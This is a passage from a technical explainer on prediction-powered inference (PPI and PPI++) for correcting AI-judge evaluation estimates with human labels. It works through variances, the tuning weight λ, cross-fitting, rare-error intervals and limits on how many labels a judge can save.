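When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate matters far more than an equal error in the sensitivity. In the harm example, if the developer set the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead of the true 0.2%, the estimated harm rate would fall from 0.020 to about 0.014. The developer would have to set the sensitivity to 0.71 instead of the true 0.50 to get the same wrong estimate.

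## What correlated errors cost in precision

When the human labels are a random sample, the judge's errors do not bias the PPI estimate, but they make it noisier. The added noise depends on how much the errors vary from item to item, not on what they correlate with.

### The variance and the interval

Suppose the judge has scored N items and humans have labelled a separate sample of n, and both samples are independent random draws from the target population. The PPI estimate is the average of f over the first sample minus the average of e over the second. Variances of independent averages add, so

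variance of the PPI estimate = Var(f)/N + Var(e)/n.

Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate both variances from the data and use them in a 95% interval:

PPI estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(f)/N + Var(e)/n).

The human-only average has variance Var(Y)/n, and its interval is ± 1.96 × √(Var(Y)/n).

In the difficulty example, the judge wrongly passes 12.6% of all answers and wrongly fails 2.9%. The squared error is 1 on those answers and 0 on the rest, so Var(e) = 0.155 − 0.097² = 0.146. Var(f) is 0.847 × 0.153 = 0.130, and Var(Y) is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. With n = 300 and N = 10,000, the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws) is 0.0250 for the human-only average and 0.0223 for PPI. The 95% margins are 4.9 and 4.4 percentage points. The human-only average would need about 375 labels to match PPI's precision, so the 10,000 verdicts improve precision as much as about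 75 extra human labels would.

More verdicts would hardly help, because Var(f)/N is less than 3% of the total variance. A million verdicts would lower the standard error only to 0.0220, the same figure given earlier for the case where the 10,000 answers are the whole target population.

For pass/fail verdicts, Var(e) depends only on the numbers of wrong passes and wrong failures. The judge makes most of its mistakes on hard answers, but its 1,260 wrong passes and 290 wrong failures would give the same Var(e) if they were spread evenly over easy and hard answers. Because the mistakes are concentrated, a developer who has recorded difficulty can remove about 12% of the variance with proportional strata.

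A large average error does not reduce precision either. If a judge gives every essay exactly two marks too many, Var(e) is zero and a single human label is enough to calculate the whole correction. A judge whose errors cancel can still be noisy. If the 1,550 mistakes in the difficulty example were half wrong passes and half wrong failures, the raw judge average would be exactly right, but Var(e) would rise from 0.146 to 0.155.

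### When PPI is worse than human labels alone

Song and colleagues point out that PPI is not automatically more precise than human labels alone. When N is large, it is more precise only if Var(e) is below Var(Y). Since e = f − Y,

Var(e) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, Y),

and this is below Var(Y) only when Cov(f, Y)/Var(f) is greater than one half. That ratio is the slope of a regression of human labels on judge scores. For pass/fail verdicts, it is the share of judge-passed answers that humans also pass, minus the share of judge-failed answers that humans pass. In the difficulty example, these shares are 85% and 19%, so the slope is 0.66 and PPI helps.

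In the harm example, Var(Y) is 0.0196. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, Var(e) is 0.0119, so PPI is more precise than human labels alone. If the judge instead flags 10% of harmless conversations, Var(e) rises to 0.100, five times Var(Y). Humans would label 9% of flagged conversations and 1% of unflagged ones as harmful, so the slope is 0.08. PPI remains unbiased, but its standard error with 300 labels is 0.0183, compared with 0.0081 for the human-only average. The human-only average would match PPI's precision with about 60 labels.

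### The tuning weight

PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge less influence. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the judge's scores by a tuning weight λ:

estimate = (human-only average) + λ × (average of f over the N items − average of f over the n labelled items).

Setting λ = 0 gives the human-only average, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. Any fixed multiple of the bracket still averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for every λ the developer chooses without looking at the labels, including negative values and values above 1.

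The variance does depend on λ. With separate samples it is

Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(f, Y)/n + λ² Var(f) × (1/n + 1/N).

This is a parabola in λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

best λ = Cov(f, Y) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)).

The best weight is the regression slope, reduced slightly because the judge's average over the N items is also noisy. In the difficulty example, the best weight is 0.66/1.03 = 0.64. A human is 66 percentage points more likely to pass an item the judge passed than one it failed, but plain PPI treats that difference as 100 points.

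At the best λ, the variance is (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)), where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels. This never exceeds Var(Y)/n. The table gives standard errors with 300 human labels and, in brackets, how many human labels it would take to match them without the judge.

| Example | Humans alone | PPI (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.0250 (300) | 0.0223 (375) | 0.0210 (425), λ = 0.64 |
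| Harm, 0.2% false alarms | 0.0081 (300) | 0.0063 (490) | 0.0062 (510), λ = 0.82 |
| Harm, 10% false alarms | 0.0081 (300) | 0.0183 (60) | 0.0080 (310), λ = 0.08 |

In the last row, tuning restores the estimate's precision by giving the judge almost no weight. A judge that wrongly flags ten conversations for every harmful one it finds provides little information.

### Judges that compress the scale

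Chen and colleagues note that language models tend to avoid extreme categories when they grade. Suppose human marks Y have a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's mark is 4 + 0.4 × Y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The judge ranks items well but gives good and bad ones marks too close to the middle. Its error is 4 − 0.6 × Y plus the noise, so the error's correlation with the human mark is about −0.95.

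Here Var(Y) is 4 and Var(e) is 1.6, so with a very large N, plain PPI makes each human label worth 2.5 labels used without the judge. But Cov(f, Y) is 1.6 and Var(f) is 0.8, so the best λ is 2. Doubling the judge's scores stretches their compressed scale and reduces the remaining variance to 0.8, which makes each human label worth 5. This is possible because the error is strongly correlated with the truth. An equally variable error unrelated to the truth would leave more variance, whatever the weight.

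Some versions of PPI++ restrict λ to values between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes λ as a constant in this range, and Arawjo keeps it there in evalstats, his software package for analysing AI evaluations. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, note that a public implementation of PPI++ also clips λ to this range, although the best value for an average can lie outside it. They add that clipping may help in practice because it prevents some overestimates of λ when labels are scarce.

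With pass/fail verdicts and pass/fail labels, capping λ at 1 doesn't reduce precision, because the slope is a difference between two shares and can't exceed 1. The cap does matter for graded scores, including a judge's stated probabilities if they all fall in a narrow range. A developer with such scores should check whether the software has set λ to exactly 1.

### Estimating the weight from the same labels

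The developer doesn't know Cov(f, Y) and usually estimates it from the same labels that go into the human-only average, so the weight λ is no longer fixed. A sample with unusual labels can produce both an unusual λ and an unusual bracketed term, and the expected value of their product need not be zero.

The exact size of this bias for a very large N appears in a paper by Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), *No Free Lunch*. For pass/fail verdicts, their formula simplifies to

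bias = λ × (2p − 1)/n,

where λ is the best weight and p is the judge's pass rate. In the difficulty example with 300 labels, the bias is 0.0015, which is small beside a standard error of 0.021. In the harm example with few false alarms, it is −0.0027. That is still less than half of the standard error, but it is 13% of the true harm rate of 0.020, and it would not average out over many evaluations of the same kind.

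Cross-fitting removes the bias. The developer splits the labels at random into two halves, estimates λ on the first half and uses it to compute the estimate on the second. The developer then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two results. Each λ is independent of the labels it is applied to, so both estimates are unbiased, and so is their average. Taking λ from an earlier evaluation also avoids the bias, though the estimate loses some precision if that value is out of date.

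Another problem with the usual interval is that it assumes the estimated λ was fixed in advance, although the developer chose it to minimise the variance in this sample. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate is always below the one for the human-only average, even when the judge's scores are pure noise. They tested this on data from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, where the correlation between predictions and true labels was 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the truth only 87% of the time, less often than those from cross-fitting or from human labels alone.

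### When there are too few labels to tune

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe PPI++ as "essentially never worse" than either human labels alone or plain PPI. Their proof is for large samples, but developers need the judge most when they have few labels. With few labels, a poor estimate of λ can add more noise than the judge removes.

Mani and colleagues find that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ has a lower variance than the human-only average only if the correlation between judge scores and human labels, positive or negative, is stronger than 1/√(n − 2). With cross-fitting, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), because each λ comes from half of the labels.

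| Human labels | Correlation needed | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

These thresholds are easy to meet, and a judge that falls short of them adds little variance. When a judge's scores are unrelated to the truth, the variance with 20 labels is about 5% higher than without the judge, or 11% higher with cross-fitting.

PPI++ needs more labels to be useful on real data than on normally distributed data. At the AlphaFold correlation of 0.81, the thresholds imply that it should help with at least 4 labels, or at least 8 with cross-fitting. In experiments by Mani and colleagues, it reduced the error only once there were about 10 labels, or 20 with cross-fitting.

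They also derive the exact variance of cross-fitted PPI++ for any distribution when N is very large. In the difficulty example with 20 labels, this gives cross-fitted PPI++ a standard error of 9.8 points, compared with 9.7 for human labels alone and 8.5 for plain PPI. Tuning λ beats plain PPI only from about 80 labels. With very few labels, a developer who has good reason to think the slope is well above one half may therefore do best to use plain PPI, which fixes λ at 1, rather than estimate λ. Without such a reason, plain PPI is risky, as the judge with 10% false alarms shows.

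Eyre and Madras studied the same problem in a dataset of more than 50,000 prompts and replies, with human labels for whether the language model refused the request. For each number of labels, they drew 350 random samples, each with 1,000 further replies that had only automatic scores. PPI++ gave smaller errors over the whole dataset than using human labels alone, but its errors were up to 20% larger for one model's replies and about 30% smaller for another's.

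They attribute the bad case to automatic scores that hardly varied. The variance of the scores, Var(f), was twice as large for the model where PPI++ did well. The formula for λ divides by Var(f), so when Var(f) is small, a slight error in the estimated covariance becomes a large error in λ. Evaluations of rare behaviour are at risk because a judge that flags 1% of conversations gives nearly all of them the same score.

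Eyre and Madras's remedy, taken from ridge regression, adds a positive constant to Var(f) in the denominator, which pulls λ towards zero and makes it less erratic. In the bad case, this gave errors about 10% smaller than those of human labels alone. The benefit was greatest at around 20 labels and faded as the number grew. The small bias remains because the developer chooses the constant by cross-validation on the same labels. Eyre and Madras measured the size of the errors, not how often intervals contained the truth.

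### Rare errors and lopsided estimates

In the harm example, 1% of conversations are harmful ones that the judge misses. A random sample of 100 labeled conversations has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. A sample of 300 still has a 5% chance.

The raw judge average is 0.012 and the truth is 0.020. Each missed harmful conversation in a sample of 100 raises the PPI estimate by 0.01. If we ignore false alarms, which appear in fewer than one sample in five, the estimate is 0.012 in 37% of samples, 0.022 in another 37%, and 0.032 or more in the remaining 26%. These values average 0.022. Each false alarm lowers the estimate by 0.01, and including them brings the average down to the true 0.020. The distribution is strongly skewed, with a cutoff on the low side and a long tail on the high side.

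With 100 labels, the normal interval here misses the truth at least 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. This is because 30% of such samples contain no judge errors of either kind, so the developer estimates both the rectifier and Var(e) as zero. The reported interval, about 0.0113 to 0.0126, then reflects only the noise in the judge's average and misses the truth. With 300 labels, only about 3% of samples contain no errors.

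The same problem occurs with human labels alone, but less often, because harmful conversations are twice as common as the ones the judge misses. A sample of 100 conversations contains no harmful ones 13% of the time. A more accurate judge makes this problem worse, because it takes more labels to find one of its errors.

A developer who finds no missed harm in a random sample of n conversations can still be 95% confident that the share of conversations with missed harm is below about 3/n. With 100 labels, that limit is 0.03, so the harm rate could be as high as 0.012 + 0.03 = 0.042. With 300 labels, the upper limit on the harm rate falls to 0.022. These limits are wide because so few labels provide little information. The normal approximation becomes reasonable once the sample contains about ten missed harms, which here would take about 1,000 labels.

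### Simulations with many kinds of judge error

Arawjo simulated nine statistical tests he had corrected with PPI. He ran each test on 2,046 artificial scenarios in which the conditions being compared were truly equal, with 200 random datasets per scenario, or about 3.7 million trials in all. The scenarios varied in judge bias, judge noise, number of items and labels, and type of score. The corrected tests kept their false-alarm rates close to the intended 5%, even when several biases acted at once. The same tests on uncorrected judge scores often produced far more false alarms.

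This is good evidence that correlated errors do not invalidate PPI in ordinary use, but it has limits. With 200 datasets, the measured false-alarm rate in one scenario has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which makes a true rate of 7% hard to distinguish from 5%. Arawjo assumed random labelling in all these scenarios, and found in separate simulations that the tests did worse when that assumption failed. He validated only two of the nine tests for pass/fail data.

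The results also come from his version of PPI++, which differs from the standard one. It pulls the estimated λ towards a more stable target when a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the labels) shows that λ is uncertain. It reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, a minimum he set partly because of Eyre and Madras's findings. A developer who uses other software with 20 labels can't assume the same error rates.

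Arawjo also advises against using judges with ρ² below 0.2, and finds that at ρ² = 0.4 a judge makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels used alone. The judge in the difficulty example falls between these values, at ρ² = 0.30. If an expert label costs several dollars and a verdict costs a fraction of a cent, saving 125 labels is probably still worthwhile.

### How many labels a judge can save

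With unlimited verdicts and the best λ, each human label gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for pass/fail verdicts, no other unbiased method can do better using only the labels and verdicts from a uniform random sample.

They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. They consider this case normal for new models, which may be better at the task than any available judge.

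A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still add little precision. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the human labels on 90% of them but has no correlation with them. Suppose another judge also agrees 90% of the time, wrongly passing 5% of all answers and wrongly failing another 5%. Its ρ² is about 0.20, so each human label gives as much precision as 1.25 labels used without the judge. If all its errors were correct answers that it failed, ρ² would be 0.44 and the figure would be 1.8 labels.

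Dorner and colleagues calculated this factor for real judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat tasks. With pass/fail verdicts, it was below two, often well below, except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and the bound depends on how the two compare.

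The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each label as useful as up to four labels without the judge. The actual gain can be much smaller. In the difficulty example, the judge is wrong on 15.5% of answers and the model on 25%, so the limit is about 3.2, but the actual factor is 1.4.

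A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed much further when grading is easier than answering. Han and colleagues' judge graded 99.4% of answers correctly when given the answer key. If the judge in the difficulty example erred on only 1% of answers, Var(e) would be at most 0.01, and with enough verdicts each human label would give as much precision as about 19 human labels without the judge. Developers can therefore often gain more precision by giving the judge a reliable reference answer than by adding verdicts or refining λ.
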